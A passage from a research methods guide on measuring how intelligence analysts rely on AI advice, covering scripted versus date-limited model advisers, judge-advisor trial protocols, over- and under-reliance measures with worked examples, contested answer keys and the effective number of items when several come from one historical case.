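The Iraqi case is therefore the most promising, but a date-limited model might give poor advice. *DatedGPT* (2026) tests date-limited and later-trained models on predicting share prices from headlines. It describes ChronoGPT's overall performance as weak, but its own date-limited model did better. A portfolio based on that model's readings of the headlines returned 28.3 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), compared with 33.0 for the version trained on later text. This suggests that a date-limited model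 can do a narrow task reasonably well, though judging headlines is much easier than weighing an intelligence file.

Builders can check such models by asking about later events. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) asked versions trained up to the time of five elections between 2000 and 2024 to name US presidents, and none gave the right winner. Builders can also measure how well a model predicts the words of documents from successive years. Its predictions should get worse after the training cutoff, as DatedGPT's did after 2020. If they don't, later text has probably got into the training data.

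### Choosing the adviser

| Adviser | What the experimenter controls | What the trial loses | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted advice | Which items get wrong advice, and the exact wording | The natural mistakes of a working system and its replies to questions | Trace every claim to the file; have readers who don't know the outcome compare the right and wrong scripts |
| Current model with the case file only | The documents and instructions the model receives | Control over recall and over which advice is wrong | Ask it to name the case; alter decisive evidence |
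| Date-limited model | Knowledge of the outcome, apart from leaks | Much of the ability of the systems that analysts would use | Ask about later events; test its predictions of later text |

For Cuba, Israel and Iraq, scripted advice is the best choice for the main trial because only a script guarantees wrong advice on chosen items. It also lets the experimenter give every participant the same words. The trial measures how people respond to that advice, and the experimenter should not present the script's accuracy as evidence about any real system.

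A current model can still help write the scripts. The builder can ask it for the best case for "yes" and the best case for "no" from the same file, then edit them to match in length and confidence. The model may argue the historically correct side more skilfully, so readers who don't know the outcome should rate both arguments before the trial. For Cuba, the builder may instead have to check each claim and rely on reasons that analysts gave at the time.

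An agency that wants to know how its analysts work with a particular model needs to use that model as a live adviser and choose an event that happened after the model's release. Even then, the experimenter should usually record the model's advice once and show everyone the same version, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. If participants need to ask follow-up questions, the experimenter should save every exchange and compare the advice each person received before comparing how far they relied on it.

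## Running the trial and scoring reliance

In the basic trial, each participant makes a first judgment, receives advice and then makes a final judgment. Psychologists call this the judge-advisor design. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses it to study people who get advice from one or several AI systems.

### The protocol

1. The participant gives consent and reads a short description of the aid, which explains that it has used only the case file.
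2. She does two practice items from an unrelated case and sees the correct answers. The aid is right on one and wrong on the other.
3. She reads the first case file. For each item she answers yes or no, gives a probability and writes a sentence of reasons. The software locks these first judgments.
4. The software shows the advice on one item, and she ticks the documents that the advice cites.
5. She gives a final answer, probability and reasons for that item, with the file still open to her. She then sees the advice on the next item.
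6. After the last case, she answers the recognition probe for every case.
7. The researcher tells her the outcomes, explains which advice was wrong, and offers her the chance to withdraw her data.

The description in step 1 has to be the same for everyone because it affects how much people rely on the advice. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, covering 129 datasets, found that people moved 32 per cent of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37 per cent when it was neutral and 48 per cent when it suggested high quality. If one group reads about "an experimental tool" and another about "the agency's new model", the groups may differ before anyone has seen any advice.

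In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) also gave participants two practice items with feedback, then no feedback on the 16 items that counted. Feedback during the main trial would teach participants how often the aid is right, and they could start following or rejecting it based on its record instead of the reasons it gives. The practice items need one piece of wrong advice because a good first impression of an AI system can increase over-reliance, according to earlier research cited in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025).

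Participants give all their first judgments on a case before they see any advice on it. Otherwise, the advice on one item could affect the first judgment on the next. Von Felten and colleagues saw a similar effect when 46 people diagnosed fictitious patients with help from an AI system that named dengue fever too often. Over the trials, participants increasingly chose dengue even before they saw the advice for each patient.

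Participants tick the documents that the advice cited, which shows whether they read the advice. This check is adapted from *More Isn't Always Better*, where participants had to pick out the features the AI had highlighted. Someone who rejects advice without reading it has under-relied if the advice was right, and has relied appropriately only by accident if it was wrong.

When a trial uses several cases, the researcher has to hold the recognition probe until participants have finished the last one. If the trial runs over several days, participants may forget when they first suspected what a case was, so the researcher can instead run the probe at the end of each day and check whether recognition rises afterwards.

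The debrief matters more here than in most experiments because professionals have spent hours reading false claims about real countries. Von Felten and colleagues used a cover story, then explained the study's true purpose at the end and gave participants another explicit chance to withdraw. The researcher should also ask participants not to discuss the cases with colleagues who haven't yet taken part.

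A small comparison group should go through the same steps but reconsider each answer without advice, because some people change their minds on a second look. If 10 per cent of this group switch answers, the researcher can't credit every switch in the main group to the aid.

### Balancing right and wrong advice

Every case needs both right and wrong advice. If all the advice on Cuba is wrong, a participant who spots one bad argument and rejects everything afterwards will get a perfect score on that case without weighing the other arguments. The correct answers also need to be balanced between yes and no, or a participant could do well by always saying yes.

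Schemmer and colleagues solved this for a simpler task, in which people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They chose four genuine and four fake reviews for which the advice was right, and four of each for which it was wrong. A historical case with four items can include one item of each kind. The table shows two scripts for the Iraqi file, with the question about the aluminium tubes reworded so that the correct answer is yes.

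| Item | Outcome key | Script A | Script B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the aluminium tubes for rockets? | Yes | Yes (right) | No (wrong) |
| Can Iraq's new missiles fly farther than 150 km? | Yes | No (wrong) | Yes (right) |
| Does Iraq have mobile biological plants? | No | No (right) | Yes (wrong) |
| Does Iraq have at least 100 tons of chemical agent? | No | Yes (wrong) | No (right) |

Half the participants, chosen at random, get script A and the rest get script B. In either script, a participant scores 50 per cent by always accepting the advice, always rejecting it, always answering yes or always answering no. Because each item appears with both right and wrong advice, the researcher can tell whether people rejected the wrong advice or just found that item easy.

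The four cases are still not fully balanced, because the alarming answer is correct only for the missiles. A participant who always expects the less alarming answer gets three of the four right. Other cases have to correct this imbalance, for the same reason that a set of cases can't consist only of intelligence failures. The missile item is also a weak test of over-reliance because the evidence in the file clearly supports yes, and few people will believe a scripted answer of no.

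Advice that keeps giving the same answer can also change how people treat the aid. In the study by von Felten and colleagues, half of each system's advice was right, but one system spread its diagnoses evenly over three diseases and the other mostly diagnosed dengue. Participants who started with a wrong answer adopted right advice 55 per cent of the time with the even system, but only 12 per cent of the time with the lopsided one. Von Felten and colleagues think some participants noticed the pattern and stopped listening. But participants had also read that dengue was very rare in Europe, so some may have been using that information sensibly. Either way, an aid that predicts an attack in every case would produce under-reliance that has little to do with the quality of its arguments.

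### What to measure

The simplest measure is the switch fraction:

switch fraction = switches to the aid's answer ÷ trials where the first answer disagreed with the advice

Because this counts good and bad switches alike, Schemmer and colleagues use two separate measures:

- **Right advice adopted** = switches to right advice ÷ trials with a wrong first answer and right advice.
- **Right answers kept** = first answers kept ÷ trials with a right first answer and wrong advice.

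Two measures of reliance are relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Subtracting the first from 100 per cent gives the rate of under-reliance, and subtracting the second gives the rate of over-reliance. Ten of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed reported the first measure, and nine reported the second.

Two figures can show whether an improvement came from people adopting more right advice or keeping more of their own right answers, which the switch fraction alone cannot show. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, people who saw only the AI's verdict adopted right advice 30 per cent of the time and kept right answers 72 per cent of the time. Another group also saw highlights on the words in the review that had influenced the verdict. This group adopted right advice 39 per cent of the time, a difference of borderline statistical significance, and kept right answers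 69 per cent of the time, which was not significantly different. The highlighting seems to have reduced under-reliance without much increase in over-reliance.

When participants give probabilities, the researcher can also measure partial movement with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − first) ÷ (advice − first)

If a participant starts at 30 per cent, reads advice of 80 per cent and ends at 55 per cent, the weight is 25 ÷ 50, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means that she didn't move, and a weight of 1 means that she adopted the aid's figure. (The review by Raees and Papangelis prints this formula upside down, which would give 2 here.)

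Unlike the switch fraction, this measure captures movement that leaves a yes-or-no answer unchanged, such as a fall from 95 to 70 per cent.

The weight of advice has several problems of its own:

- It takes no account of whether the advice was right, so the researcher should calculate it separately for right and wrong advice.
- It has no value when the first judgment equals the advice. The researchers behind *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* treated such answers, 0.67 per cent of theirs, as missing, and those behind *Belief Revision and Delusions* excluded 2.33 per cent for the same reason. The share could be higher in an intelligence trial, because people tend to choose round figures and the script probably uses them too.
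- It can fall below 0 or rise above 1 if the final judgment lies outside the range between the first judgment and the advice. In *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*, this happened in 2.67 per cent of cases, and the researchers followed common practice by changing those values to 0 or 1.
- It is unstable when the first judgment is close to the advice. Someone who goes from 75 to 85 per cent after advice of 80 per cent gets a weight of 2 for a small change.

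An average weight can also mislead. According to *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, studies of this design typically report a mean of about 0.3. That could mean everyone moved 30 per cent of the way towards the advice, or that three people in ten adopted it completely and seven ignored it. An agency would respond differently to each case, so a trial report should show how the weights are spread.

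### Trials where the first answer agrees with the advice

The switch fraction and both measures from Schemmer and colleagues leave out trials where the participant already agreed with the aid. The measures of appropriate reliance in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), another experiment on AI advice, also leave out these trials.

But the aid can do harm in those trials. Suppose a participant puts the chance of missiles in Cuba at 35 per cent, reads wrong advice that puts it at 20 per cent, and lowers her estimate to 15 per cent. Her answer is still "no", so none of the yes-or-no measures changes, but her squared error rises from 0.42 to 0.72. Her weight of advice is 1.33, and the usual correction to 1 would hide that her estimate fell below the advised figure. The researcher should therefore report the average change in probability for these trials separately, and compare it with the change in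 the group that reconsidered without advice.

The two measures also depend on which first answers are wrong. In a hypothetical set of 60 trials, every first answer is wrong and all the advice is right. Participants adopt the advice in 27 of the 30 trials with easy mistakes and 18 of the 30 with stubborn ones, which makes 45 of 60, or 75 per cent. Training then teaches them to avoid the easy mistakes on their own. Only the stubborn ones remain, so adoption falls to 18 of 30, or 60 per cent. The training appears to have increased under-reliance, yet participants now end with the right answer in 48 of the 60 trials instead of 45. The researcher should therefore always report the accuracy of first and final answers next to the measures of reliance.

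### A worked example

Suppose a trial with yes-or-no items produces 200 answers, 100 with right advice and 100 with wrong advice. In 100 of the 200, the participant's first answer disagrees with the advice. On a yes-or-no item one of the two must then be right, which gives these results:

| | Trials | Switched to the advice | Kept the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer wrong, advice right | 60 | 45 | 15 |
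| First answer right, advice wrong | 40 | 16 | 24 |
| All disagreements | 100 | 61 | 39 |

The switch fraction across the 100 disagreements is 61 per cent. Participants adopted right advice in 45 of 60 trials, so the rate of under-reliance is 15 of 60, or 25 per cent. They kept their own right answers in 24 of 40 trials, so the rate of over-reliance is 16 of 40, or 40 per cent. Their final answers were right in 69 of the 100 disagreements.

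The same results could give a very different rate of over-reliance under another definition. Raees and Papangelis's formula divides the 16 bad switches by all 100 disagreements, which gives 16 per cent. If over-reliance simply means following wrong advice, it can also include the 60 trials in which the participant and the aid were both wrong from the start. If participants kept those answers, they followed wrong advice in 76 of 100 trials. Anyone comparing two studies needs to check which trials are in the denominator before concluding that one group was more careful.

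### Reporting results under each plausible key

Suppose one item in this trial is contested. Everyone received the same advice on it, and that advice was wrong under the main key. The item supplies 10 of the 40 instances in which a participant had the right answer but received wrong advice, and participants switched in 8 of those 10.

Reversing the key makes the first answers in those 10 trials wrong and the advice right. The 8 switches that counted as over-reliance then count as appropriate reliance, and the 2 refusals count as under-reliance.

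| | Main key | Key to the contested item reversed | Contested item left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice adopted | 45 of 60 (75%) | 53 of 70 (76%) | 45 of 60 (75%) |
| Wrong advice followed (over-reliance) | 16 of 40 (40%) | 8 of 30 (27%) | 8 of 30 (27%) |
| Final answers right, in disagreements | 69 of 100 | 75 of 100 | 67 of 90 (74%) |
| Switch fraction | 61% | 61% | 53 of 90 (59%) |

Scoring one item differently lowered over-reliance by 13 points, though nobody's behaviour changed. If an agency had required over-reliance below 30 per cent, the aid would fail under the main key and pass under the other, so the trial didn't settle whether to accept the aid.

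The researcher should therefore list every plausible key before collecting data and report the results under each one. The keys differ only on contested items, not on settled ones such as the presence of missiles in Cuba. Two contested items give four possible keys, and three give eight. With more than three, it is usually enough to report the lowest and highest results, along with the result when the contested items are left out. If the outcome key and the evidence key differ, the same table can include both.

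Giving different participants opposite advice on a contested item reduces the problem. Suppose a second group had received the other answer, and its 10 trials were among the 60 with right advice. If this group also switched in 8 trials, reversing the answer key would move 10 trials and 8 switches in each direction, and over-reliance would stay at 40 per cent. The results would no longer depend on the disputed answer, but only because participants were equally willing to switch to either side. Such an item measures how easily the aid persuades people, but not whether they can tell good advice from bad.

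### Why items from one case count for less

A trial with 24 items from 6 cases provides less information than one with 24 items from 24 cases. Participants answer all four Iraqi items from the same incomplete file and in the same frame of mind, so someone who misjudges Saddam Hussein's intentions will probably make several related mistakes.

Statisticians describe this with a correlation between results on items from the same case. A correlation of 0 means that doing badly on one item says nothing about the others, and a correlation of 1 means that all the items in a case succeed or fail together. When each case has the same number of items, the effective number of items is:

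effective items = total items ÷ (1 + (items per case − 1) × correlation)

With four items per case and a correlation of 0.3 between items from the same case, 24 items are equivalent to about 13 independent ones (24 divided by 1 + 3 × 0.3, or 1.9). For an analyst who gets 60 per cent of the items right, this widens the margin of error from about 20 percentage points either way to about 27.

| Cases | Items per case | Total items | Effective items |
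|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 24 | 12.6 |
| 6 | 10 | 60 | 16.2 |
| 12 | 2 | 24 | 18.5 |
| 24 | 1 | 24 | 24.0 |

Adding cases helps much more than adding items from the same cases. With six cases and this correlation, the effective number of items can't exceed 20, however many the builder writes. Twelve cases with two items each give a higher effective number than six cases with ten each. Two items can't cover all four combinations of answer and advice, though, so the builder has to balance the combinations across pairs of cases.

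The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption. If it were 0.1, the 24 items would be equivalent to about 18 independent items, and if it were 0.5, to fewer than 10. A pilot can give a rough idea of the true value, but six cases are too few to estimate it well.

Recruiting more participants doesn't make up for having few cases. A hundred analysts who answer 24 items each produce 2,400 answers, but all of them concern the same six cases. If the wrong advice on Cuba is unusually persuasive, it may sway many of the participants who receive it, and the researcher may mistake the effect of one good script for a general weakness in analysts. The statistical analysis should therefore allow for differences between cases and items as well as between participants. A simple check is to calculate the results six times, leaving out a different case each time. If over-reliance stays near 40 per cent, no single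 case produced it, but if it falls well below that when Cuba is left out, the result depends largely on that case.

Scores for individual analysts are even less certain. With 24 items, a participant gets wrong advice on 12. If she starts with the right answer on half of those, her over-reliance rate is based on six trials from a few cases, so agencies should not use it to judge her.

### What may carry over to live work

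An aid in daily use should be right more than half the time, and how often it is right greatly affects participants' final accuracy. In the worked example, participants' first answers were right in 80 of 200 trials. If they kept every answer that agreed with the advice, their final answers were right in 109, so the aid raised accuracy from 40 to about 55 per cent. With the same habits and an aid that was right 90 per cent of the time, they would reach about 79 per cent. That is a large gain over 40 per cent, but less than the 90 per cent they would have scored by accepting all the advice.

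Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, argue that researchers should distinguish reliance from accuracy, because when an aid is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more often will raise accuracy, even if they are no better at spotting its mistakes. Schemmer and colleagues set the standard that a person with an aid should do better than either the person or the aid alone. In a balanced trial, the aid scores 50 per cent by design, so doing better than the aid alone proves little.

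Even the projected 79 per cent depends on people's habits staying the same. Schoeffer and colleagues cite research in which people relied too much on highly accurate systems and too little on weak ones. Analysts who have found an aid right for months will probably check it less than participants who first used it that morning. Raees and Papangelis note that few experiments have followed reliance over time, so most are of little help here.

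The trial also differs from everyday use because it asks for a first judgment, whereas in everyday use the advice often comes first. Making that judgment may change what people do next. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* describes a common tendency to give one's own estimate too much weight, partly because people stay close to the figure they started with. A trial that requires a first judgment may therefore show less over-reliance than an office where the analyst opens the aid's summary before reading any reports. To test this, the researcher can show a random third of participants the advice together with the file, then compare how often their final answers match wrong advice with how often everyone else's do.

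Findings from other fields suggest caution about the size of any effect. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of personalized AI advice, reviews experiments in which people discounted advice that differed greatly from their first view, though clinicians in one study moved towards an algorithm's estimates even when they strongly disagreed at first. In another study, radiologists thought less of identical advice when it carried an AI label, but the label didn't change how much they relied on it. Explanations have sometimes increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, unlike the word highlighting in Schemmer and colleagues' experiment. If the direction of an effect varies from task to task, an agency can't assume that a result from hotel reviews or the Cuba case will hold for its own work.

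Comparisons between versions of an aid are probably more useful than the rates themselves. Suppose over-reliance is 40 per cent when the advice is a bare paragraph and 25 per cent when each claim links to a document. Neither figure predicts how often analysts will over-rely on the aid at work, but the difference is a reason to try the links there, particularly if it appears in most of the cases.

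Reliance is harder to score in conversations with a language model. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that people use such models over many exchanges, so there may be no single moment when they accept or reject advice. An answer can also be partly right. An analyst might reject a model's conclusion that Iraq has chemical weapons but accept its mistaken claim that two reports came from different sources, and the switch fraction would miss the analyst's reliance on that claim.

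Ibrahim and colleagues suggest tracking how reliance changes from one exchange to the next, measuring how much of the model's text survives in the final draft, and recording whether people check sources. In a historical trial, the researcher can plant an error in the advice and see whether participants open the document that contradicts it. Surviving text is weaker evidence, since an analyst may have kept a sentence after checking that it was correct.

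They also propose judging reliance by results when a task has no right answer. Someone who relied on the model and didn't achieve what she wanted would have over-relied. This could work for writing a computer program, but in intelligence, careful analysts would count as over-relying if they accepted well-supported advice that turned out to be wrong.

An agency can check some of the trial's findings in live work without planting errors, which could corrupt real assessments. For a random sample of questions that should have clear answers within a few months, the software asks analysts for a probability before and after it shows them the aid's output. The agency scores both probabilities once the answers are known. The main limitation is that the aid may make too few mistakes to show how analysts respond to them. If it is right 95 per cent of the time, it gives wrong advice on only five of 100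 questions. If analysts start with the right answer on 40 per cent of those five, the agency has only two chances to see whether they switch from a right answer to a wrong one.
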